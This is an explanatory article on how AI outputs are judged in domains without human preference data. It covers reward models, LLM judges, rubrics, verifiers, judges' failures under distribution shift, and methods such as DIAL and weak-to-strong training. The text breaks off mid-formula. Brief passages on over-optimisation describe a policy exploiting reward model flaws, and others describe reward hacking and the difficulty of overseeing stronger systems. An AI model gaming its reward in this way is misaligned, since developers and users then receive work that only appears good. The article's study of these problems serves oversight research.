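# Judging AI outputs in domains without human preference data

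## How AI outputs are judged, and what a new domain lacks

Developers train and compare AI models by judging their outputs. The judge, which scores or ranks the outputs, can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a language model instructed to assess them. Most judges rely at some point on preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs people found better. Companies have gathered many such records for everyday requests, like explaining a fact or drafting a letter, but few or none for novel research, for long runs in which a model uses tools over many steps (agent runs), or for code in systems that hardly anyone outside one firm has seen. Models now work in all of these areas, and their work there still has to be judged.

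### From a choice to a training signal

The standard way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the process into three stages. First, a developer trains a language model that can already predict text on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. Next, people compare pairs of model answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

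In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert attributes much of the method's success to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The person chose the second answer. The resulting record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The chosen answer is more up to date, longer and more cautious, and a reader can't tell from this one record which of those qualities mattered to the person. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative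 on the screen, and sometimes both answers are wrong.

The second model is the reward model. Developers usually make one by taking a language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting in its place a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. To fit those numbers to people's choices they need an assumption that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network's output can be negative, so one writes p as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

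P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. During training, the penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If they chose A, the penalty is about 0.31. If they chose B, it is about 1.31, and the training step moves the scores towards ranking B above A.

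The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73 per cent, so a score by itself has no meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. The formula also assumes that everyone chooses by the same scale. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

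One common refinement accounts for differences in annotators' reliability by multiplying the score difference by a factor β for each person. At β = 1 the example above still gives 73 per cent, but at β = 0.2 it gives 55 per cent. Liu and colleagues add that a single β per person is too simple, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a person's β can be high for recipes and close to zero for compiler bugs.

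The model in training is called the policy. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, partly because a policy optimised heavily against the reward model can find answers that exploit its flaws. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A simpler use of the reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the recorded choices without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and still needs preference data.

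Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs outside the training set that it puts in the same order as people did. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half correct in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A reward model that orders 70 pairs out of 100 correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 20 therefore has an accuracy of 75 per cent, and random guessing gives 50. The measure ignores how far apart the model's two scores are. It also needs a reference judgment that the tester treats as correct, whether from experts, a stronger model or a later outcome. A domain without preference data therefore lacks the usual means of both training and testing a judge.

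### Reward models, LLM judges, rubrics and verifiers

A trained reward model runs quickly and takes little compute. Its standard of quality comes from its training pairs and the language model it is built on, and it returns a number without an explanation.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess outputs, sometimes with extra training for the job. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, ignoring their order and length. It must then give a short explanation, followed by a verdict for either answer or a tie. Setting up an LLM judge requires no new labels, so it is the obvious thing to try in a new domain. However, the underlying model has usually been through RLHF, so people's choices in older domains still shape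 its verdicts.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an output, often specific to one prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria, identifying the cause of a fault (3 points) and citing evidence (2 points), and one undesirable criterion, inventing a reference (1 point). An answer that identifies the cause, cites nothing and invents nothing scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The arithmetic is simple, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and a judge, typically an LLM, has to decide whether the answer meets each one.

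A verifier checks an output against something fixed, such as a known answer, a set of software tests or the rules of a proof checker. This involves no preferences, so developers with a good verifier can do without preference data for the part of the task it checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verification requires a checkable truth. Researchers call a domain non-verifiable when it has no such truth or when nobody can check a response against one directly. Many tasks are verifiable only in part. Tests can show that a program returns the right totals on the cases they cover, but not whether the next engineer will be able to maintain it.

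### What "no preference data" can mean

The phrase covers three quite different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

In the mildest case, people could supply the labels but have not done so. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts in its own programming language, and a coding model offers two patches for a rounding error. A dozen engineers at the bank could read both, run them and say which is better, but no one has asked them. The obstacles are money, time and organisation, and they can be substantial. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small, describes a typical delivery period of six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. Labels also work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, since models differ in the patterns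 of their answers, so a domain labelled two model generations ago may need labelling again.

On some questions, competent people disagree and nobody can say who is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual when it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can still make progress on it by argument. One of its examples is whether the best moral theory is utilitarianism, which holds, roughly, that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for well-being. A developer can ask a panel of philosophers to choose between an essay for utilitarianism and an essay against it, but it is unclear what their choices measure. If half the panel firmly prefers each essay, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two essays equal scores, just as it would if every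 panelist were indifferent. More data would not solve the underlying problem, which Liu and colleagues describe as a choice of target: an average over everyone, the view of some group, the view of one person, or a compromise that holds up reasonably well across all of them.

Cooper and colleagues think that the arguments are easier to judge than the conclusion. Their example is the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when quantities of well-being are infinite. If the essay explicitly restricts itself to finite cases, a utilitarian and an opponent can both see that the objection is nearly irrelevant. So experts may disagree on a question but still agree on many of the comparisons within it. Reasonable annotators can also differ over ordinary preference data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, so disagreement does not clearly set these questions apart.

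The hardest case is when no available person can judge reliably. For example, a model might propose two explanations of why a new alloy weakens with age. Both rest on patterns in a large set of measurements that no metallurgist has absorbed, and the experiment that would decide between them takes ten years. Specialists can read the two proposals and pick one. Their picks will have the same format as any other preference data and can be used to train a reward model, but they may reflect little more than which proposal reads better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, and in this case nobody could catch the mistake.

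Difficulty alone does not put a task in this group. If a model writes a proof in a proof checker's language, the checker can determine whether it is valid, even if no living mathematician could have found it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from having learned facts about the universe that people have not. Theoretical work on supervising stronger systems generally assumes that some procedure can certify a correct answer, but facts of this kind may not come with anything a person can check.

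The cases differ in how the reliability factor β applies. At the bank, some people have a high β, but no one has asked them for judgments. On utilitarianism, there is no single agreed r for β to multiply. With the alloy, β is near zero for everyone available to judge, so a bigger budget would buy more judgments that are close to random, or worse than random if fluent writing tends to win.

One piece of work can fall under several of these headings. Cooper and colleagues mention voting theory, where a proof can show that a set of requirements is inconsistent, but people can still disagree about which requirements a voting rule should meet. A model's paper on voting theory would contain both proofs and arguments about requirements, and a single overall score would mix the correctness of the proofs, which can be checked, with the choice of requirements, which is contested.

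### Why the gap matters more as models improve

RLHF relies on people being able to recognise good work that they could not easily have produced. This assumption is safe for an answer about South African politics but not for the alloy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) attributes failures of human evaluation to limited expertise, cost or scale. Better models make all three problems worse because their work is harder to follow, requires more expensive specialists to assess, and is produced in much larger quantities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can act faster than a person can review what it did.

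Preference data accumulate in domains where people find outputs easy to judge. Unless collection keeps pace with what developers want models to do, the labelled domains will cover a shrinking share of those tasks. The tasks left out include the work people most want checked. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Proposals include debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. It also identified no literature on how people could oversee AI work produced in bulk, for instance when AI systems write the code and run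 the experiments in AI research.

### Why a judge returns a score anyway

A reward model scores any text it is given, even when it has no basis for judging it. Its final layer turns an internal representation of the text into a number, and the score for a metallurgy proposal looks just like the score for a letter of complaint. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, no threshold on the raw score marks the point at which the material has become unfamiliar. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that standard reward models output a single value and ignore the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite sample of the enormous domain of language. Some researchers build reward models that output a range instead, and treat a comparison as uncertain when the two ranges overlap. With a standard reward model, even a predicted preference of 50 per cent is ambiguous, since it can mean that two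 answers are equally good or that the model has no basis for comparing them.

LLM judges have more room to express doubt, at least in principle. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a basic LLM judge as a mapping from an output and some supplied context to a verdict. When the deciding fact is in neither the output nor the context, and the model did not learn it in training, the verdict has to come from the model's prior expectations. The survey warns that this may penalise valid but new approaches, which is a problem when judging research. The missing fact can also be mundane, such as whether the bank's patch works when someone runs it, which may not be clear from the patch's text.

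A judge could be allowed to abstain. The idea goes back to Chow, who showed in 1957 that a character-recognition system should decline to name a letter when no candidate is probable enough. But this rule helps only if the judge's confidence drops when it lacks a basis for a verdict, which may not happen in an unfamiliar domain. The judge's instructions may also leave no room for abstaining. MT-Bench's instructions let the judge declare a tie, meaning that two answers are equally good, but not report that it cannot tell. Adding that option may not be enough, since according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), LLM judges under-use verdicts that favour neither side even when their instructions permit them. If a judge gives a baseless score during training, it changes the policy just as much as an equal score with good grounds.

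## How learned judges perform outside the domains they were trained on

Researchers test how a judge performs on unfamiliar material by training it on one labelled dataset, the source, and testing it on another, the target, whose labels they kept out of training. The difference between the two datasets, called a distribution shift, can be in the subject, the difficulty of the questions, the models that wrote the answers, or what people want from an answer. Judges perform much better under some of these shifts than others.

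### GENIES, an early test

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Six categories contain large shifts, such as from Python programming to US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The shifts in the other two are meant to mislead, because the better answer lacks some feature that better answers usually have. The paper tested reward models based on LLaMA, an early family of open language models, with up to 30 billion parameters.

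The reward models performed surprisingly well under the large shifts between training and test data. One trained only on Python problems ordered 84 per cent of the US history pairs correctly. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, reached 75 per cent accuracy on much harder ones.

Reward models trained on ordinary instructions did badly on the traps. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. The models often gave the higher score to the answer that would earn the money. They also favoured common human misconceptions, and favoured accurate answers when the prompt explicitly requested inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise a persona, roughly the agreeable and helpful writer common in internet text, rather than to check whether an answer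 followed the instruction.

Clymer and colleagues compared their 30-billion-parameter reward model with a crude judge that always picks the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the language model rates as more probable on average. The reward model agreed with this judge on 70 per cent of target pairs, but with the correct labels on only 66 per cent. One explanation is that lower-perplexity answers usually win in the source data, so training taught the model to prefer them. If so, reward models should favour such answers more when trained on source datasets where they win more often, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models learn features more easily when those features are common in the language model's pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak too.

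"Generalization Analogies" tests seven training methods on 15 of the hardest shifts it found between a training domain and a target domain. Its main measure is (S − Z) / T, where S is a model's accuracy on the target domain after training on the other domain, Z is the accuracy of a rule that picks the answer with lower perplexity, and T is the accuracy a model can reach when trained on labels from the target domain. Standard fine-tuning scored 4 per cent on average, against a ceiling of about 48 per cent. The best method, which uses the average difference between a model's internal representations of good and bad answers, scored 12 per cent, but its accuracy was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. When training and test data came from the same dataset, standard fine-tuning was more accurate than this method, at 94 per cent against 86 per cent.

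Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the traps. These models are all small and old by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The pattern of good average transfer with severe failures in specific cases has held up better than the percentages.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge can face unfamiliar answers even within the subject it was trained on, because developers keep replacing the models it scores. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising one model's style. A judge also had to pick the correct answer in both presentation orders, so independent random guesses would score 25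 per cent.

Singh and colleagues trained three open models as judges with each of three methods, using answers from older, weaker models. All nine judges did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as a failure to generalise. However, their full results show that the three models also did worse on the newer answers before any training as judges, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Much of the drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

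| Judge built on | Newer answers, before judge training | Newer answers, after judge training | Gain from training on newer answers instead | Unseen questions, before judge training | Unseen questions, after judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −3.2 to −5.5 | +0.3 to +7.0 | −0.7 to −1.7 | −2.1 to −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −1.6 to −4.0 | +2.0 to +7.6 | −0.1 to +0.4 | +0.6 to −6.4 |
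| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9 to −6.2 | +1.1 to +5.9 | −0.3 to +0.3 | −2.4 to −10.2 |

*Changes in accuracy on the mathematics problems, in percentage points. Ranges cover the training methods and, for unseen questions, both older and newer answers.*

The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges go out of date, because it comes from testing old and retrained judges on the same new answers. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in every case, by up to 7.6 points. They also remained usable on the older answers, where their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of the old judges.

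Giving the old judge some further training on newer answers takes less compute than training a judge from scratch. The paper describes this as a balanced way to adapt, but with one of the training methods, it improved accuracy on newer answers less than training on them from scratch did. The gains for the three models were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points with further training, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points with training from scratch.

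The results for unseen questions are clearer. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy on fresh answers to training questions and to held-out questions from the same collection. Accuracy was lower on the held-out questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The untrained models' accuracy barely differed between the two sets, so the gap comes from the training. The judges may have partly memorised the solutions to the training questions, although the researchers did not test for that.

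The judge whose score fell 10.2 points on unseen questions still reached 71 per cent on them, up from 38 before training, so it kept about three quarters of its improvement. A test on familiar questions alone would have overstated the benefit of training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, scores fell less, by at most 1.8 points for newer answers and 4.5 for unseen questions.

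### A new subject

Accuracy can fall much further when the subject changes. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained only on mathematics ranked about 97 per cent of held-out mathematics pairs correctly, but only 51 or 52 per cent of pairs from general chat and code, barely better than guessing.

Training on several subjects does not guarantee transfer to another. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways of training an LLM judge on three specialist domains. On a test of ordinary chat, which was not among the three, the model scored 59.4 per cent before this training, 61.0 after one method and 58.1 after the other. On creative writing, the judge with the higher chat score led the other by 5.3 points when choosing the best of several answers, but trailed by 2.8 when comparing two. The results are close and depend on the test format, so it is hard to say whether the specialist training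 helped or hurt.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a learned judge of agent runs separately on new models and new benchmarks. It measures how well the judge distinguishes runs with different outcomes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On runs by a model absent from the training data, the judge averaged 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for models it had been trained on. On benchmarks absent from the training data, it did no better than the same text encoder without the training, and sometimes worse, regardless of the size of the training pool.

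Learned judges do not always perform worse outside their training domain. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole, and finds that those trained on mathematics were about as good at selecting programs as those trained on code. Perhaps this is because checking that one step follows from the last is similar in both subjects. *ContextPRM* (2025) builds on that idea by training a process reward model to assess whether steps fit together, and reports better results in non-mathematical fields, where earlier models had struggled. However, mathematics and code both have strict rules and checkable results, so transfer between them is weak evidence for transfer from mathematics to, say, the design of a field study.

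Prompting a general model to act as a judge, without further training, avoids overfitting to a source dataset but does not make the model equally accurate in every domain. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small language models this way and found gaps of under 10 to nearly 40 points between accuracy on mathematics and on general questions, depending on the model family. Fine-tuning can also make a judge less reliable outside its own evaluation format. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) swapped test sets among four fine-tuned judges, some trained to compare pairs and others to grade single answers. Each came close to GPT-4 in its own format but did much worse in the others, while GPT-4 performed well across formats. Le and colleagues found a similar problem in judges trained on a weaker model's labels, whose gains in the source domain often fail to transfer.

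### A familiar subject with different preferences

Even within one subject, people can want different things from an answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the example of defining armed robbery. A terse, formal answer suits someone who needs a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A judge that always prefers the same kind of answer will get one of these cases wrong.

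Zhou and Li's benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For every answer, a language model wrote a request that only that answer fits well. Zhou and Li tested 24 judges, including conventional reward models and prompted language models. The best judge picked the right answer out of four 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97 per cent. Choosing from four is harder because the judge has to rate the right answer above all of the other three.

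The benchmark also includes each request in three wordings with the same meaning. The prompted model with the top score ranked the four answers identically across all three wordings only 16 per cent of the time. A much smaller conventional reward model was about as accurate, at 49.16 per cent, and gave consistent rankings 58 per cent of the time.

RMGAP uses familiar types of tasks from chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and language models wrote both the answers and the tailored requests. Its scores are evidence that judges adapt poorly to what a particular person asks for. They don't measure accuracy on new subject matter, so a judge could score well without knowing anything about a field such as metallurgy.

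### Shortcuts in the training data

Preference data records which answer people chose but not why, so a reward model can fit the data using any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer. A shortcut is a feature that predicts people's choices in the source data but isn't what they valued. Relying on it raises accuracy on that data but may not help in the target domain, and may even lower accuracy there.

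Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in reward models trained on PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, and on a related dataset called Community. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 samples, with each pair of answers included in 20 and left out of five. They could then compare the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice with and without that pair in its training data. If the average probability were 0.95 with the pair and 0.40 without it, the difference of 0.55 would measure how far the model had to memorise that choice because it could not infer it from the other choices in its training data.

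In PRISM, which contains answers from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models had learned that certain models' styles usually win, and had memorised exceptions. That knowledge is of little use once developers replace those 21 models. In Community, the competing answers came from a single model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut, but a different accident of data collection appeared. Participants with less formal education came almost entirely from a second round of recruitment, and the reward models predicted their choices much less accurately unless those choices were in the training data.

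The pattern was similar for length and compliance. The reward models did well on unseen pairs when people had preferred the longer or more compliant answer, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal or a very brief reply. Verhoeven and colleagues expect reward models to default to favouring length and compliance on pairs further from the training data. A judge that favours length by default would then be a poor fit for someone who wants a one-line patch for the bank's rounding error.

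The reward models also memorised many easy pairs, in which one answer was far better than the other. The Bradley-Terry penalty may encourage this, because widening a correct score difference from 1 to 3 cuts the penalty from about 0.31 to 0.05 without changing the order of the answers. This left less of the models' capacity for difficult pairs, where memorising exceptions could have been useful.

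These experiments used a model with only a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The findings also show only which features are associated with memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues say that establishing causes would require editing the models' internal representations.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by changing the input. The task is to find the step at which an agent's run went wrong. In the dataset, a boundary in the text happened to reveal that step, and four fine-tuned judges scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent. The researchers then added text that moved the boundary but not the error. Two judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and two with 8 billion lost 31 and 36. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points when the same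 text was added. When the researchers added a sentence without moving the boundary, the two judges they checked lost no points. The original scores alone could not have distinguished these judges from ones that had checked the run.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model also affects which cues it relies on. A policy trained by direct preference optimisation can itself serve as a judge. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

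r(x, y) = k × ln( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ),

where π is the probability the trained policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and k is a positive constant. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the score is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. Researchers call this an implicit reward model. An explicit one is the usual kind, with its own scoring layer.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on data like their training data. They also tested both kinds in five settings where the data differed from the training data. Three settings used different datasets, one changed only the prompts, and one changed only the models that wrote the answers.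 Across these settings, the implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

The difference between explicit and implicit reward models is modest, but it affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind to guide two further rounds of training for a small policy. The policy guided by the explicit model won 13.9 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, against 11.1 per cent for the policy guided by the implicit one. Zhou and Li also found that an explicit reward model did better on RMGAP, with 63 per cent pairwise accuracy against 55 per cent for an implicit one from the same model family.

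An implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a graph problem in which the correct answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Their implicit reward model told correct from incorrect routes 99 per cent of the time but could not produce a single correct one. This counts against the explanation that implicit models have a harder job because they must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them.

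Their own explanation concerns tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Consider one training step on a chosen and a rejected answer. In a simplified explicit model, where only the scoring layer changes, the step moves the score of any other answer in proportion to

h(other) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ),

where h is the model's internal representation of an answer and the dot measures how closely two representations line up. These representations largely capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains as well. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the answers share the same tokens. Making one word more probable takes probability away from words that could have stood in its place, and a paraphrase may use exactly those words. Its score can therefore fall even though it means the same thing.

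Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. This is far below chance and means they nearly always preferred the disagreeing answer.

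After training on general chat data, explicit models outperformed implicit ones by 66.5 per cent to 60.2 when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the answers, but implicit models led by 72.0 to 62.1 when the subject changed to mathematics and code. The researchers leave the cause of this reversal to future work. Lin and colleagues tested shifts mostly among chat, question-answering and summarisation datasets, which may explain why they found such a consistent advantage for explicit models. A developer who expects new wordings has good reason to choose an explicit model, but the evidence does not support the same advice for new subjects.

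### The labels these tests depend on

Researchers can count a judge's errors only if they know the right verdicts, so every target in these experiments had labels. In most respects, these targets are more like the bank's patches, which people could judge, than the alloy explanations, which nobody could. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment, and that methods that help on these tasks may not help on tasks that people cannot judge.

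Researchers defend tests of transfer from easier to harder problems by analogy with wind tunnels, where engineers try out aircraft parts before flight. If a judge trained on easy mathematics fails on university mathematics, there is little reason to trust it on problems that no mathematician can assess. Success makes transfer to those problems more likely, but how much more depends on how similar the second step is to the first, which nobody can measure directly without labels for the harder problems.

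The need for labels also affects which cases get into a test. Singh and colleagues kept a question for a given model only if its 20 attempts included both a correct and an incorrect answer. This removed problems too hard for the weaker models or too easy for the stronger ones, and left 36 to 65 per cent of the mathematics questions, depending on the model. When people supply the labels, the cases they find hardest to judge are likely to be dropped or labelled unreliably. If experts and a judge both favour confident writing, a test against the experts' choices will count the shared mistake as a success.

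Clymer and colleagues propose testing judges on tasks where language models already outperform people but the correct answer is known, such as predicting the next word of a text. The judge would have to assess answers that people can't, but researchers could still count its errors.

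## Training a judge for a domain that has no labels

A developer with no labels for a domain usually has other resources, such as unlabelled answers from that domain, preference data from another domain, easier problems with known solutions, or people who understand part of the subject. Researchers have used each of these to build judges or estimate a model's accuracy. Every method relies on an assumption about the target domain that nobody can check without labels from that domain.

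### Making two domains look alike

Suppose the bank has thousands of unlabelled patches in its own programming language, and a large public set of Python patches labelled with people's preferences is available. A reward model trained on the Python patches may represent the bank's patches so differently that the boundary it learned between good and bad Python doesn't work on them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that uses unlabelled text from the target domain, here the bank's patches, to bring the two sets of representations closer together.

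DIAL puts two small output layers on one language model. The reward layer gives each prompt and answer the usual score, and the critic layer gives it a second number, d. Training combines two losses. The source loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, averaged over the labelled source pairs. The domain loss needs no labels, because it compares source texts with target texts whatever their quality:

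domain loss = (average d over source texts) − (average d over target texts).

In each round of training, we first adjust the critic to make this difference as large as possible, with a penalty that stops d from changing too steeply between nearby representations. The largest difference the critic can reach approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. If every target point lay 3 units to the right of a matching source point, the distance would be 3. We then freeze the critic and adjust the language model to shrink the difference, while the source loss keeps good and bad source answers apart. If this works, the representations of source and target texts end up mixed together, and the same boundary separates good from bad in both.

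Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model in four settings. They compared it with a reward model trained only on source labels and with one trained on target labels, which DIAL did not use.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Forum posts rewritten in formal English to the original posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
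| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short fragments of arguments to whole student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

*Pairwise accuracy, averaged over subsets of the data. The last row instead gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human scores.*

DIAL matched the target-trained model only on the translations, which were the same kind of forum answers machine-translated into another language. In the safety setting, source and target came from the same dataset, so DIAL was getting more out of ten labels rather than transferring to a new domain. Of the four settings, the essays come closest to a really different task, and there DIAL closed about a seventh of the gap to the target-trained model. Two simpler methods, which add ordinary text prediction to the preference loss, did slightly better than DIAL on rank correlation (each about 0.56),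 though DIAL did better on a second measure of correlation.

The target domain can also be a policy's own latest answers, which drift away from the ones people labelled during training. Wu and Choudhury realigned the reward model after each round of reinforcement learning, and the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model. They used a set of questions, only some of which should be refused (one harmless question asks how to kill a Python process).

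The method's weakness is that the domain loss matches the source and target clouds as wholes and does nothing to place good target answers next to good source answers. Wu and Choudhury illustrate this with a task of picking the odd one out from five foods. DIAL was right 56 per cent of the time on unseen food categories, compared with 32 per cent for source labels alone and 20 per cent for guessing, so it often avoided the shortcut of picking whatever was not, say, a dessert. But if every source list had four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list had four vegetables and a fruit, the model could align the two datasets and do well on the source while learning only to avoid fruit. It would then get every target list wrong, because the fruit is the right answer there.

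The paper also proves that error on the target is at most error on the source plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, where K limits how steeply the reward can change. The proof assumes that both domains share one true reward function. It also uses the distance between the prompts and answers themselves, whereas training shrinks the distance between their representations. If the model represents the bank's bad patches the same way as good Python patches, the distance between representations can be zero while the judge gets nearly every comparison at the bank wrong. To rule this out, someone would have to mark some of the bank's patches as good or bad.

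### Unlabelled answers and borrowed preferences

Unlabelled answers can also be useful before any preference training. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first train a language model to write two answers to each prompt, then fine-tune it on labelled pairs to name the better one. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.1 per cent on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, compared with 80.7 for the same kind of judge without the first stage and 74.1 for a conventional reward model. When the target was summarisation, using unlabelled summaries in the first stage gave 74.7 per cent, compared with 67.4 for other unlabelled text. Every version in that comparison also had 5,000 labelled summaries, so the result shows that unlabelled summaries can help a judge get more out of target labels, but doesn't test whether it can do without them.

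A larger model can also supply the missing labels, a method called pseudo-labelling. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did this for news summaries, using human preferences only for summaries of Reddit posts. They paired a larger model's summary of each article with the dataset's original summary and recorded the larger model's as preferred. They mostly trained policies rather than judges. With direct preference optimisation, the policy trained on Reddit preferences beat the original news summaries in 58 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained on pseudo-labels did so in 79 per cent.

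The improvement came with a loss of variety. About a tenth of the summaries from pseudo-labelled training followed one template, opening with "The article discusses", and the larger model used it at almost the same rate. Only about 0.2 per cent of the human summaries did so. The LLM judge used to calculate the win rates did not detect the repetition, since each summary read well on its own. A reward model trained on such pairs could fit them just by recognising the larger model's style. The method depends on the larger model's answers being better in the target domain, which is least certain when the field is new to that model too.

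### Weak teachers and strong students

If the best available judge is unreliable, a developer can use weak-to-strong training, which means training a stronger model on the judge's labels and hoping that the student turns out better than the teacher. The method is meant for cases like the alloy, where people would be the weak teacher, but in experiments researchers use a small model instead so that they can score the result against known labels. The method could work if the strong model has already learned a good deal about what makes an answer good and flawed labels are enough to bring this out.

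The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

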